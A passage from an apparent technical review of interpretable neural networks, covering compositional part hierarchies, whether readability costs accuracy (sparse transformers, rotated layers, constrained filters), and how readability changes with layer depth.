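| 4 (objects) | 256 | 1 | 1/256 |

With sharing, the vocabulary below the object level has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 features. If every object had its own copies, it would have 256 × 14 = 3,584. The saving in computation is similar. In Yuille and Mottaghi's notation, the cost is

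with sharing: |D₀| C Σ Mₕ qʰ

without sharing: M_H |D₀| C Σ rᴴ⁻ʰ qʰ

where |D₀| is the number of positions in the image, C the number of arrangements to check at each position, Mₕ the number of features at level h, q the share of positions kept from one level to the next, r the number of parts per feature and H the number of levels. The sums run over the levels. For the example, they give 4 and 585 times |D₀|C. Adding a fifth level with 1,024 objects would raise the shared cost from 4 to only 5.

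These savings depend on how the vocabulary grows. In the example, each level has four times as many features as the level below, which exactly balances the loss of positions. Yuille and Mottaghi also looked at vocabularies that an earlier program had learned from real images. These grew quickly at the lower levels and shrank near the top, and sharing still helped.

Sharing parts saves no computation on an ordinary serial computer when Mₕ = rᴴ⁻ʰ, so that the lowest level has the most features and each higher one has fewer. This formula leaves one object at the top, with each part used once, so there is nothing to share. A parallel machine could still do the work quickly, but it would need an exponential number of nodes. Yuille and Mottaghi suggest that the formula might describe appearance rather than shape. A model of fur needs many local patterns of light and dark, but a higher level may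 only need to record "cat fur" or "fur".

Fidler and colleagues measured how much object classes share parts of their shapes by teaching their system 15 classes one after another. The lower layers grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of classes. Even swans and the fronts of cars, which have no complex parts in common, shared low-level parts. The layer of whole outlines grew in proportion to the number of classes. The complete vocabulary took up 1.6 megabytes.

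### Features that draw the image

Lázaro-Gredilla, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Compositional Feature Learning*, define features by what they draw. Their hierarchical compositional network (HCN) is a procedure for generating black-and-white images, and learning means finding the features that best account for the images it receives. A single layer has four arrays of zeros and ones. W holds the features, each a small picture such as a letter. S marks where each feature goes, R is the clean drawing, and X is the image with noise. The model is

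p(S) = ∏ p_Sˢ (1 − p_S)¹⁻ˢ, over every entry s of S

p(W) = ∏ p_Wʷ (1 − p_W)¹⁻ʷ, over every entry w of W

R = min(1, Σ_f S_f ∗ W_f)

p(X = 1 | R = 0) = p₁₀ and p(X = 0 | R = 1) = p₀₁

A small p_S favours few placements, and a small p_W favours features with few pixels. The convolution (∗) copies each feature f to its marked positions. Taking the minimum with 1 is a logical OR, so a pixel where two letters overlap is on. The last line gives the chance that noise flips a pixel.

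A deeper HCN first picks a class and then one of several templates for it. The template places features, each of which is an arrangement of features from the layer below. Between layers, a pooling step moves each active feature to one of M positions in a small window, with probability 1/M for each. In a 3×3 window, every position has a probability of 1/9. The log probability of a whole set of images is a sum over these steps:

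log p = Σ_ℓ log p(W^ℓ) + Σ_n [ log p(C_n) + log p(S_n^L | C_n) + Σ_ℓ ( log p(R_n^ℓ | S_n^ℓ, W^ℓ) + log p(U_n^ℓ | R_n^ℓ) + log p(S_n^(ℓ−1) | U_n^ℓ) ) + log p(X_n | S_n^0) ]

Here n indexes the images, ℓ indexes the layers up to L, C is the class, and U denotes the shifts. Each image has its own placements and shifts, but all images share the features W.

The program searches for the most probable features, placements and shifts together, using max-product message passing. Each message is a number that estimates, using one part of the model, how much the log probability would rise if a variable were 1 instead of 0. The program passes messages from the pixels up to the class and back down many times, then sets each entry of W to 1 if its messages add up to more than zero. This method isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, and the messages may not converge, but Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues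 report consistently good results with a suitable order of updates.

One of the messages shows how the model separates overlapping parts. Suppose two features could both account for a pixel. Let b be the evidence that the pixel is on, and r the evidence for the rival feature. The message from the pixel to the other feature is

min(b + max(0, r), max(0, r) − r)

When b = 3 and the rival is unlikely (r = −5), the message is 3, so the pixel counts fully as evidence for the feature. If the rival is instead well supported (r = 4), the message is 0 because the rival already explains the pixel, which statisticians call "explaining away". Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues argue that earlier generative models failed to recover building blocks because they either lacked this step or mixed positive and negative weights.

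### Do the building blocks come back?

To test this, the researchers made images whose parts are obvious to a person and gave HCN one image at a time, with no labels. They compared it with NOCA, an earlier method for a similar problem. If the recovered features are real building blocks, storing the features, their placements and the remaining errors should take less space than storing the image. The table gives the size of that encoding relative to the image. (The paper's caption has the ratio upside down, but its results only make sense this way round.)

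| Image | HCN | NOCA |
|---|---|---|
| Two bars | 83% | 84% |
| Symbols | 11% | 85% |
| Clean letters | 38% | 98% |
| Noisy letters | 73% | 102% |
| Text | 28% | 84% |

On the clean letters, HCN took 25 minutes and NOCA took 11 hours. Compression is indirect evidence that the features are the ones a reader would pick, but a program that cut the letters up arbitrarily would probably have needed more placements and compressed them less.

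Another test used two layers. Each image combined a square or a circle with one of two diagonal lines, and both the shapes and the individual pixels shifted slightly at random. From 100 unlabelled images, HCN recovered the parts at both layers almost perfectly. It then identified which of the four combinations was present in all but 60 of 10,000 new images. The conditions were ideal because the researchers had matched the network's architecture and noise settings to the program that made the images.

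### The same forward pass as a convolutional network

Once HCN has learned its features, it can classify an image in a single upward pass. No messages have come down from the class yet, so every rival feature counts as very unlikely and explaining away has no effect. Each pixel therefore sends its full message to every feature that includes it. Adding up these messages is a convolution with weights of 0 and 1. The pooling step passes up the largest message in its window minus a constant, which is max pooling. Copying the features into a convolutional network with linear activations would therefore give the same classifications.

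Because the weights are only 0 or 1, a feature that draws an L-corner gets the same sum from an L as from a cross that contains one, just as the toy unit with two positive weights did. The description "L-corner" is therefore exactly right for what the feature draws, but too narrow for what activates it in the forward pass. If the model also has a feature for crosses, further passes could correct this mismatch by explaining the corner away.

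HCN's features are readable because they have to reproduce the image and because the model favors few features and few pixels, not because of the form of its forward pass. When Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues trained a convolutional network of the same form to classify the images of squares and circles, it learned very different features.

### Three variations

Tabernik, Kristan and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Deep Compositional Networks*, kept ordinary training and changed only the form of the weights. Each filter is a sum of Gaussian blobs,

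W = Σ w_k G(μ_k, σ_k)

where G is a blob centred at μ with width σ. Backpropagation, the usual method for working out how each parameter affects the error, adjusts every blob's weight, position and width.

The researchers trace a unit's blobs down to the pixels to see what it responds to. In a network trained on computer-generated pictures of kitchen objects, most second-layer units represented edges at various orientations, and some represented corners. This visualization leaves out negative weights above the first layer, so it has the same weakness as any name based only on positive connections.

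The definitions are also rather long. Each of the second layer's 16 units starts with 64 blobs, four for each of 16 inputs. Pruning removed or merged about 400 of the layer's 1,024 blobs, leaving about 39 per unit, and lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Only a small number of the remaining blobs have high weights, but a unit's definition is still longer than "a horizontal edge to the right of a vertical one".

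*Greedy Structure Learning of Hierarchical Compositional Models*, by Kortylewski, Wieczorek and colleagues (2019), addresses a circular problem in learning an object's parts from cluttered photographs. A program must locate the object to learn its parts, but it needs the parts to locate the object. Their method trains each new part in competition with a random "background" part. Patches that the background part explains better don't count towards the new part, which can then specialise in a recurring pattern, such as the marks on a watch dial. The program adds parts until another one no longer helps, and adds layers the same way. It then assembles the object from the top down, starting with the largest part.

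The program learned a bicycle model that reuses the same wheel part, which an earlier method with a fixed structure couldn't do. It also learned the parts of a windmill but failed to assemble them. Its definitions assume that the angles between parts stay about the same, but those angles change as a windmill's sails turn.

Satkiewicz (2024), in *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, built a four-layer network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. Each layer has a plain description:

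1. Sort each pixel's brightness into off, undecided or on.
2. Check whether the pixel lies on a bright line at any of 32 angles.
3. Compare the result with eight learned shapes, each in 32 slightly shifted, stretched or rotated versions, and keep the best match for each shape.
4. Answer "3" if one of four shapes is present and the other four are absent, and "5" in the reverse case.

The description of layer 4 is approximate because the layer adds and subtracts match scores, so a strong match can outweigh a weak one on the other side. The shapes in layer 3 are learned pictures rather than lists of parts. Reducing the number of shapes from eight to two lowers accuracy on images altered to fool the network by only about two percentage points, so one flexible template per digit accounts for most of that accuracy. The network is very readable, but it provides little evidence about whether a deep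 hierarchy of parts would be.

### Shapes and digits, but not varied photographs

The main objection to these models is that they work on outlines, digits and small datasets, while ordinary networks became the usual choice for recognizing varied photographs. The table compares each model with the ordinary network tested in the same paper, if there was one.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Ordinary network |
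|---|---|---|---|
| Fidler and colleagues, 2014 | Caltech-101 (101 kinds of object), 30 training images per class | 66.5% | 65.5% (from 2009) |
| Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2016 | MNIST digits, 40 training images per class | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Tabernik and colleagues, 2016 | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in 10 classes) | just under 70% | about the same |
| Tabernik and colleagues, 2016 | PaCMan (the kitchen objects, 20 classes) | 64–67% | 64–67% |
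| Kortylewski and colleagues, 2019 | Four Domain (10 classes), trained on one image source and tested on another | 30–66% | no comparison |
| Satkiewicz, 2024 | MNIST, only 3s and 5s | 99.5% | no comparison |

The differences are small, but none of the comparisons is with a large network trained on a large dataset. The Caltech-101 result uses only the first three layers of the vocabulary, followed by a standard linear classifier, so it is evidence for the corners and junctions rather than for the whole hierarchy. Fidler and colleagues state that compositional models don't match the deep convolutional networks that appeared from 2012. Satkiewicz also tried a larger version on all ten digits of MNIST, which is an easy test, and got about 98%, much like the ordinary network in Pan and Zhang's comparison.

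One reply is that the comparison is unfair on resources. Fidler and colleagues estimate that deep networks have about a thousand times as many weights as their model and need a thousand to ten thousand times as many training images. That is a real advantage where images are scarce. But when Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues gave HCN and a convolutional network the same 400 digits, HCN still did slightly worse on clean images. (They had chosen the convolutional network's settings using the test images, which favours it a little.)

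HCN did better on all six kinds of damaged digit, without retraining. With random noise, its error rate was 20.7%, compared with 39.3% for the convolutional network, and with added clutter it was 37.2%, compared with 55.8%. With a grid drawn over the digits, both networks got most images wrong, with error rates of 68.5% for HCN and 82.7% for the convolutional network. Part of HCN's advantage with noise comes from its design, because changing the noise settings in its forward pass doesn't change which class gets the highest score. HCN would be hard to scale up, because storing the messages for those 400 digits took about 150 gigabytes of memory. An online version avoids this by processing a few images at a time, but the researchers demonstrated it only on small artificial images of letters.

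Kortylewski and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure for their model, because it learns to reconstruct objects and is naturally less accurate than methods that learn only to tell them apart. Their model also provides the object's position, its parts and its separation from the background. The shape vocabulary shows the same trade-off. When Fidler and colleagues put 15 classes into one vocabulary, detection was worse than with separate vocabularies for 11 classes, the same for two and better for two. They attribute the losses to the lack of any training to distinguish similar classes. This explanation is fair, but it implies that the features people can read as parts aren't the ones that best separate the classes.

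The lack of some basic features may matter as much as the training. The shape vocabulary starts from contours, so it cannot represent colour or fur. Textured regions also produce many stray edges, which cause false detections. Fidler and colleagues proposed adding texture and colour. InceptionV1 suggests that this could work, because its high-low frequency detectors are readable arrangements that require "fine detail" as a basic feature. However, the analysis of sharing implies that it may save little if texture needs a huge number of low-level patterns.

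Some useful features are also hard to write as short lists of required parts. The boundary unit in mixed3b adds up several cues, none of them required. A product of scores would drop to nearly zero when one cue is missing, so a compositional model would need a separate definition for each sufficient combination of cues. Tabernik and colleagues' units can add up evidence in this way, and their network matched the accuracy of an ordinary network of similar size. Their result suggests that giving each part an explicit position reduces accuracy only a little, at least in a small network, as long as the lists of parts can be long and training can choose the weights.

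Satkiewicz accepts that the approach may not carry over easily to colour photographs. Someone has to specify which changes leave a feature the same, such as small shifts and rotations for a pen stroke, and these are harder to specify for photographs. Satkiewicz calls early results on CIFAR-10 promising but warns that they depend on engineering those changes carefully.

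## What readable features cost in accuracy

Compositional models have roughly matched small ordinary networks, which leaves open whether readability would lower the accuracy of a large one. A short argument seems to show that readability must have a price:

1. Among all networks of a given size, the readable ones form a subset.
2. The best member of a subset can't be better than the best member of the whole set.
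3. So insisting on a readable network can lower accuracy but never raise it.

If A is a network's accuracy on new images, R the set of readable networks and N the set of all networks, the second step is

max A over R ≤ max A over N

This inequality is true, but step 3 doesn't follow from it. The two sides can be equal, in which case readability costs nothing. The inequality also compares the best networks in each set, and training rarely finds the best one. It searches for a network that does well on the training images, which may do less well on new ones. Suppose there were only four networks:

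| Network | Readable? | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 100% | 88% |
| B | no | 97% | 93% |
| C | yes | 96% | 92% |
| D | yes | 90% | 85% |

Unrestricted training selects A, which is 88% accurate on new images, while training restricted to readable networks selects C, which is 92% accurate. The inequality still holds because B is more accurate than C, but neither kind of training selects B.

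Network A has partly memorised its training images. Memorisation is more likely when there are few images, so a constraint is most likely to help when data are scarce. The constraint still has to suit the data. Even with few training digits, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' compositional network didn't beat a convolutional one on clean images.

### Rudin's case against an inevitable trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She argues that simple models often predict about as accurately as complex ones when the data is well prepared and the inputs already mean something, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. Readable models also help people notice problems in the data,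 and fixing those makes the next model more accurate.

Rudin argues more generally that a limited amount of data can't determine which model is best, so many different models usually have nearly the same accuracy. These models are called the Rashomon set. If the set is large, Rudin argues, it probably contains a readable model.

Results on tabular data fit the first argument. In *Compositional Function Networks*, Li (2026) tested XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the Explainable Boosting Machine, a readable method that adds up a separate curve for each input. The readable method correctly classified 97.4% of breast tumours, compared with 95.6% for XGBoost, and 100% of wines, compared with 94.4%. The differences are only about two tumours out of 114 and two wines out of 36, and Li ran both methods with default settings. The results are therefore evidence that readability did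 not reduce accuracy here, but they don't show that it improved accuracy.

Images are a harder case because a single pixel means very little. Rudin and her colleagues built ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts it has learned and bases its answer on how similar they are. But Shen, Wei and colleagues object in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) that ProtoPNet doesn't ensure that each filter has a clear meaning. ProtoPNet can therefore give a readable reason for an answer even if its layers aren't readable.

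The Rashomon argument also has a gap, because an enormous set of accurate models can contain very few readable ones, and someone has to find them. Rudin accepts that readable models can take considerable computation and expertise to build.

### Rotating a layer's axes

An experiment with AlexNet produced a large family of equally accurate networks that differ in readability. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, rotated the axes of one layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation by 45 degrees shows what this does to two units:

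| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| violin | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

"Dog" describes unit 1 perfectly, but rotated unit 2 responds equally to dogs and violins. The rotation loses no information, though. The next layer can recover unit 1's output by giving both rotated units a weight of 0.71, which yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for a dog and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for a violin.

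The same trick works with any number of units. Let f(x) be the layer's output for image x, g the rest of the network, and Q the rotation. The rotated layer outputs Qf(x). If we also replace g(r) with g(Qᵀr), the network computes g(QᵀQf(x)), which equals g(f(x)) because QᵀQ is the identity. The rotated network therefore gives the same answer as the original for each image.

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet to classify scenes, then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of its fifth convolutional layer. The number of different concepts that had a matching unit under Network Dissection fell by 80%. Partial rotations lowered the number gradually. It also fell when they applied ten random rotations to each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects.

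They also checked that a network can learn from rotated features. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier, then retrained the top layers from scratch with and without a rotation in between. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it.

Two networks can agree on every image while one has a fifth as many distinct detectors as the other, so accuracy doesn't determine readability. This also illustrates the gap in the Rashomon argument. Every rotation gives another equally accurate network, but picking one at random is a poor way to find readable units. Ordinary training found much more readable axes than chance did, although its objective didn't include readability.

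The experiment starts with fairly readable units and makes them less readable, so it doesn't prove that unreadable units can be made readable without losing accuracy. Rotation can't do this when a layer stores more features than it has units, because no rotation can then give each feature its own unit. The 80% figure also applies only to single units and to the concepts on Network Dissection's list. A person who describes directions instead of units can still find the old features, because the rotation only changes their coordinates.

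Other changes to AlexNet affected readability much more than accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it lets the axes rotate more easily during training. In a version of AlexNet without its fully connected layers, tripling the units in the fifth layer produced many more distinct detectors, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard network's. Widening the layer further added few new detectors.

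### Three kinds of cost

The trade-off argument compares networks of the same size, but discussions of what readability costs often mix this comparison with two others:

- **Accuracy at equal size:** how much accuracy changes when researchers train the same kind of network with a readability constraint.
- **Extra computation:** how much more computing a readable network needs to match an ordinary one.
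- **Replacement loss:** how much accuracy disappears when a description, or a simplified version, takes the place of a trained network.

The subset argument applies only when comparing the accuracy of networks of equal size. A wide readable network isn't in the set of narrow networks, so it can match or beat the best of them, but it needs more computation.

### Tying filters to object parts

The most direct way to measure accuracy at equal size is to add a readability term to the training objective of an ordinary network. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this for filters (the units of a convolutional layer) near the top of several image networks. They wanted each filter to respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head, without using any labels for parts. For each filter, the method works as follows:

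1. Assign the filter to the category whose images activate it most.
2. On each image, find the position where the filter responds most strongly.
3. Multiply the filter's activation map by a template centred on that position, and set negative results to zero. This removes activity far from the peak.
4. During training, reward maps that fit one such template on images of the assigned category, and maps that are inactive on all other images.

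The template's value at distance d from the peak, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, is

t = τ × max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

where n is the width of the map and τ is a small constant. On a map 14 positions wide, t is positive up to three steps from the peak and negative beyond that. For images of other categories, the target template is −τ everywhere. The extra loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates:

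loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

Here x is an activation map, T is a template, and p(x|T) increases as the map fits the template better. The loss is low when each map clearly fits one template and no other.

To measure readability, Zhang and colleagues compared each filter's active region with labelled animal parts. A filter matched a part on an image if their intersection over union (IoU) exceeded 0.2, five times Network Dissection's threshold. The filter's score was the share of images on which it matched its best part. For VGG-16, a standard image network, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.77 in networks that recognise a single category, and from 0.71 to 0.94 in one that distinguishes six. Some of this gain comes directly from the template, because the researchers scored the filters after it had removed activity away from the peak.

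Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points in networks trained to recognise a single category. The largest drop, from 98.7% to 95.4%, more than tripled the error rate. In networks that distinguish six or 30 kinds of animal, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 8.0 points, but the modified networks also had one more convolutional layer than the ordinary ones, which may explain some or all of the gain. Zhang and colleagues expect accuracy to fall a little when there are many categories, because each category would have only a few filters.

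The method also discourages categories from sharing parts, even though sharing keeps compositional vocabularies small. Each filter belongs to one category, so a network for vehicles would need separate wheel filters for cars and bicycles. In practice, the animal filters mostly represented heads.

Shen and colleagues wanted filters that could also represent larger regions without a fixed shape, such as the sky. They divided a layer's filters into groups and trained each group to respond in the same places. Their loss is

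loss = −Σ_k (similarity within group k) / (similarity between group k and all filters)

The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their activation maps plus 1. If there are two groups of two filters, and filters in the same group have a correlation of 0.8, each filter has a similarity of 2 with itself and 1.8 with its partner. The total similarity within a group is then 2 + 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6. If the groups are uncorrelated with each other, the ratio of a group's internal similarity to its total similarity with all filters is 7.6/11.6, or 0.66. If filters in different groups have a correlation of 0.5, the ratio drops to 7.6/13.6, or 0.56. Training therefore favours high correlation within groups and low correlation between them. As training changes the filters, a clustering step reassigns them to groups.

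Shen and colleagues measured how mixed each filter's active region was. A filter that covers only heads gets the best score, and one that covers heads, bodies, legs and background equally gets the worst. Because a layer could score well by covering very little of the image, they compared networks at equal coverage. Their filters were less mixed than those of ordinary networks, which did little better than randomly shuffled maps. But the categories are coarse (the head includes the eyes, ears and nose), so the measure can't distinguish a filter for the left ear from one for the whole head.

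Accuracy fell in 16 of 19 comparisons on animals, birds and celebrity faces, and rose in the other three. The changes ranged from −2.2 to +0.5 points and averaged about −0.7. Zhang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both report 89.7% accuracy for an ordinary VGG-16 that distinguishes six kinds of animal. Zhang and colleagues' constraint raised this to 91.6%, while Shen and colleagues' lowered it to 87.5%. Even for one network and one task, the effect of readable features on accuracy depends on the constraint and on whatever else changes with it.

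Both methods constrain only one or two high layers, and most of each network starts with weights from ordinary ImageNet training. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy a network would lose if every layer were readable. Pan and Zhang's digit network had two readable layers and lost no accuracy, but MNIST is too easy for that result to settle the question.

### Products and formulas instead of ordinary units

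Other researchers have changed what a unit computes. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, introduced the χ-net, which uses multiplication instead of ReLU. Each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

h = (a · x)(b · x)

A unit that multiplies two sums can detect corners without a threshold. If one sum responds to a vertical line and the other to a horizontal line, their product is zero unless both lines are present. A constant input of 1 allows one sum to equal 1, so the unit can pass on the other unchanged. The output of L stacked layers is a polynomial in the pixel values of degree up to 2ᴸ, so a three-layer network can multiply up to eight pixel values together.

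The network has no ReLU, so Dooms and colleagues can analyse the weights of all its layers together. Their algorithm finds the directions in each layer that matter most to the whole network, ranks them and removes the least important. They tested it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, converted to greyscale.

Dooms and colleagues claim in their abstract that χ-nets are as accurate as their baselines, but their own results show a gap:

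| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | −1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | −2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | −1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | −1.5 |

The evidence for readability is a set of pictures. The most important input patterns look like edge detectors and rough digits, and patterns traced back from the last layer look like typical digits. The paper doesn't include written descriptions of these patterns or test such descriptions on new images. It also reports that about 90% of the weight in the first two layers after the input patterns goes to interactions with the constant, so these layers mostly add patterns, and most of the multiplication happens in the last layer. This makes the network easier to analyse but gives it fewer levels of composition than its depth suggests.

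Li's Compositional Function Networks are built from named mathematical functions, including straight lines, bell curves, sine waves and the Gabor filters found in early vision. The network can apply them in sequence, combine them in parallel, or choose between them depending on the input. In the simplest cases, the result is a formula that readers can check. Given noisy data from a swinging motion with amplitude 2.0 and frequency 1.5, a network with a single sine block recovered an amplitude of 1.9988 and a frequency of 1.4999.

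On images, the networks become more accurate as they become more like ordinary ones. Accuracy was about 97% on MNIST, a little below that of Pan and Zhang's ordinary network. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Li tried three versions:

| Version | Main building blocks | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CFN-Conv | layers of convolution blocks | 85.11% |
| DeepCFN | convolution and pooling blocks, arranged like a residual network | 93.79% |
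| Hybrid DeepCFN | the same, with batch normalisation and attention between channels | 96.24% |

DeepCFN appears to lose no accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with ordinary residual networks, which reach 93–94% according to Li, but its convolution blocks contain learned filters, just like an ordinary network's. Calling a block "convolution" describes its operation but doesn't specify which inputs activate its units. Li acknowledges that the hybrid version gives up some readability and leaves a way of measuring this to future work. Without such a measure, we can't tell from the CIFAR-10 results how much accuracy is lost by making units readable.

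### Paying with computation

Language models provide the clearest evidence about extra computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models with mostly zero weights, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and kept progressively fewer during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

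The models learned to predict Python code. To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a fixed level of performance with everything outside it frozen at its average value. The readability score is the average number of connections in these circuits, and fewer connections mean a more readable model.

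They then plotted circuit size against the model's overall prediction error, with one point per model. Two changes moved the points in different ways:

- If the model's total size stayed the same and more weights became zero, the circuits shrank but the prediction error rose. This is a trade-off at equal size.
- If the number of nonzero weights stayed the same and the model became wider, the circuits shrank and the error fell too.

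Width helps, perhaps because it lets a model spread the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons. With a million nonzero weights and 10,000 neurons, each neuron has 100 on average. With 100,000 neurons, each has ten, and there are many more ways to choose which neurons to connect.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models at the same prediction error. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect this to fall somewhat, since training leaves many neurons inactive and better software could take advantage of the zero weights. They doubt, however, that sparse models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones, and they had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

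A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, so the researchers also studied the circuits for three tasks by hand, which took about a day each. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

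In another task, the model must decide whether one or two square brackets should close a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail, which it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. A successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than circuit size, but the researchers picked the three tasks because they looked simple, and some components don't keep a single meaning outside their task.

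A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also counts the zeros as trivially explained. In a model where 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, that alone would make 99.9% of the weights count as explained, so the fraction of nonzero weights explained is the more useful figure. These models still need extra computing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists as a limitation, along with the difficulty of scaling up.

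Limiting the number of active neurons may reduce accuracy less than limiting the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories and let only the eight most active neurons in each MLP layer affect the output. They had another language model describe 100 neurons, then use each description to distinguish ten examples that activated the neuron from ten that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test.

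| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the same prediction error as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, with the same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, with eight neurons active at a time | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Width alone explains little of the improvement. Because the test uses random inactive examples, descriptions that are too broad can still score well, but this applies to all three models.

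Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the prediction error constant. Compared with an ordinary model, however, the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons for the same error. It must also calculate all 8,192 activations before picking the top eight, so even if it then skips the inactive neurons, its MLP layers need about four times as many multiplications as the ordinary model's. That is far below the 100 to 1,000 times reported for sparse weights, though the models are very small and the two teams measured readability differently.

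### Putting a simplified version in the network's place

Gao and colleagues' circuits also come close to measuring replacement loss, since everything outside the circuit stays frozen. But the researchers fixed the permitted error in advance, at a level corresponding to about 86% probability for the right answer, and let the circuit's size vary. A stricter limit requires more connections. They therefore measured how many connections a given performance requires, rather than how much performance is lost by using a description. Each circuit also handles only one choice between two answers, so it can't show how well the model would write code with only the described parts left.

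Some studies of image networks have measured the loss in accuracy directly. Dooms and colleagues could remove about 70% of the dimensions of their three-layer χ-net without lowering its accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. Bağcı and colleagues replaced a layer's activations in DINOv2 with an SAE's reconstruction, and accuracy fell by about two points.

These replacements are still lists of numbers. An SAE feature that someone has named "dog" keeps its exact direction and strength when it goes back into the network, but the word "dog" doesn't specify either one. Running a network from its written descriptions would probably lose more accuracy, especially where a feature's strength carries information. In the bracket circuit, for instance, one channel's strength records how deeply the lists are nested, so the description "inside a list" would not be enough to choose between one closing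 bracket and two.

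## Whether deeper layers stay readable

Olah estimated that the team cataloguing InceptionV1 understood about 80% of the units in the early layers well, but only about a quarter of those in the later layers. This suggests that layers become harder to describe with depth, but the estimate reflects one team's confidence about one network. Studies using independent raters have produced conflicting results. In AlexNet, the last convolutional layer scored best. In most of the nine image networks in a later study, depth made little measurable difference. In vision transformers, scores fell in the middle layers and recovered near the output. Part of the conflict comes from differences in what the raters saw and what they were asked to do.

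### Five layers of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues tested whether phrases that people had written for an earlier study described the units in all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet that classifies scenes. For each unit, raters hired online saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and said whether the phrase described most of the patches. A unit counted as interpretable if the raters agreed with the phrase. For these units, a second group of raters judged the phrases again, and raters also judged the labels that Network Dissection had chosen.

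| Layer | Interpretable units | Share of the layer | Phrases a second group accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 91% | 71% |

(The last two columns are shares of the interpretable units only.)

The share of units with an agreed phrase is lowest in layer 2 and highest in layer 5, the deepest layer. Even there, about a quarter of the units have no agreed phrase, so none of the five layers meets the definition of a readable layer. The test is also lenient, because a phrase has to fit only "most" of 15 patches, so it can pass with eight (a precision of 0.53), and the raters saw only the strongest activations. If a unit must satisfy both groups of raters, the shares drop to about 37% in layer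 2 and 69% in layer 5.

How much the share of describable units rises with depth depends on the words used to describe them. The share with an accepted Network Dissection label rises steadily, from 22% in layer 1 to 28%, 35%, 40% and 54% in the layers that follow. With people's phrases, the rise from the first layer to the last is much smaller, and layer 2 falls below layer 1. The units are the same, so much of the steady rise comes from Network Dissection's list of concepts. Bau and colleagues note that the list's colours and textures are good matches for only a minority of units in the lowest layer.

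Some of the rise with depth may also come from how the raters see. The second group agreed with the phrases most often in layer 5, where more units detect objects and parts. Bau and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognising and agreeing on objects and parts than on the shapes and textures of lower layers. If so, the lower units may be just as consistent in what they respond to.

### A test without words

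A rater may reject a phrase because of its wording rather than because the unit is unclear. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided this problem with a task that needs no words. Participants see nine images that activate a unit most and nine that activate it least. They then choose which of two more images, one from each extreme, activates the unit more. Random guessing scores 50%.

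The researchers tested 767 units from nine image networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, and about 76,000 passed their quality checks. Average scores were around 80% for every network when the examples were photographs.

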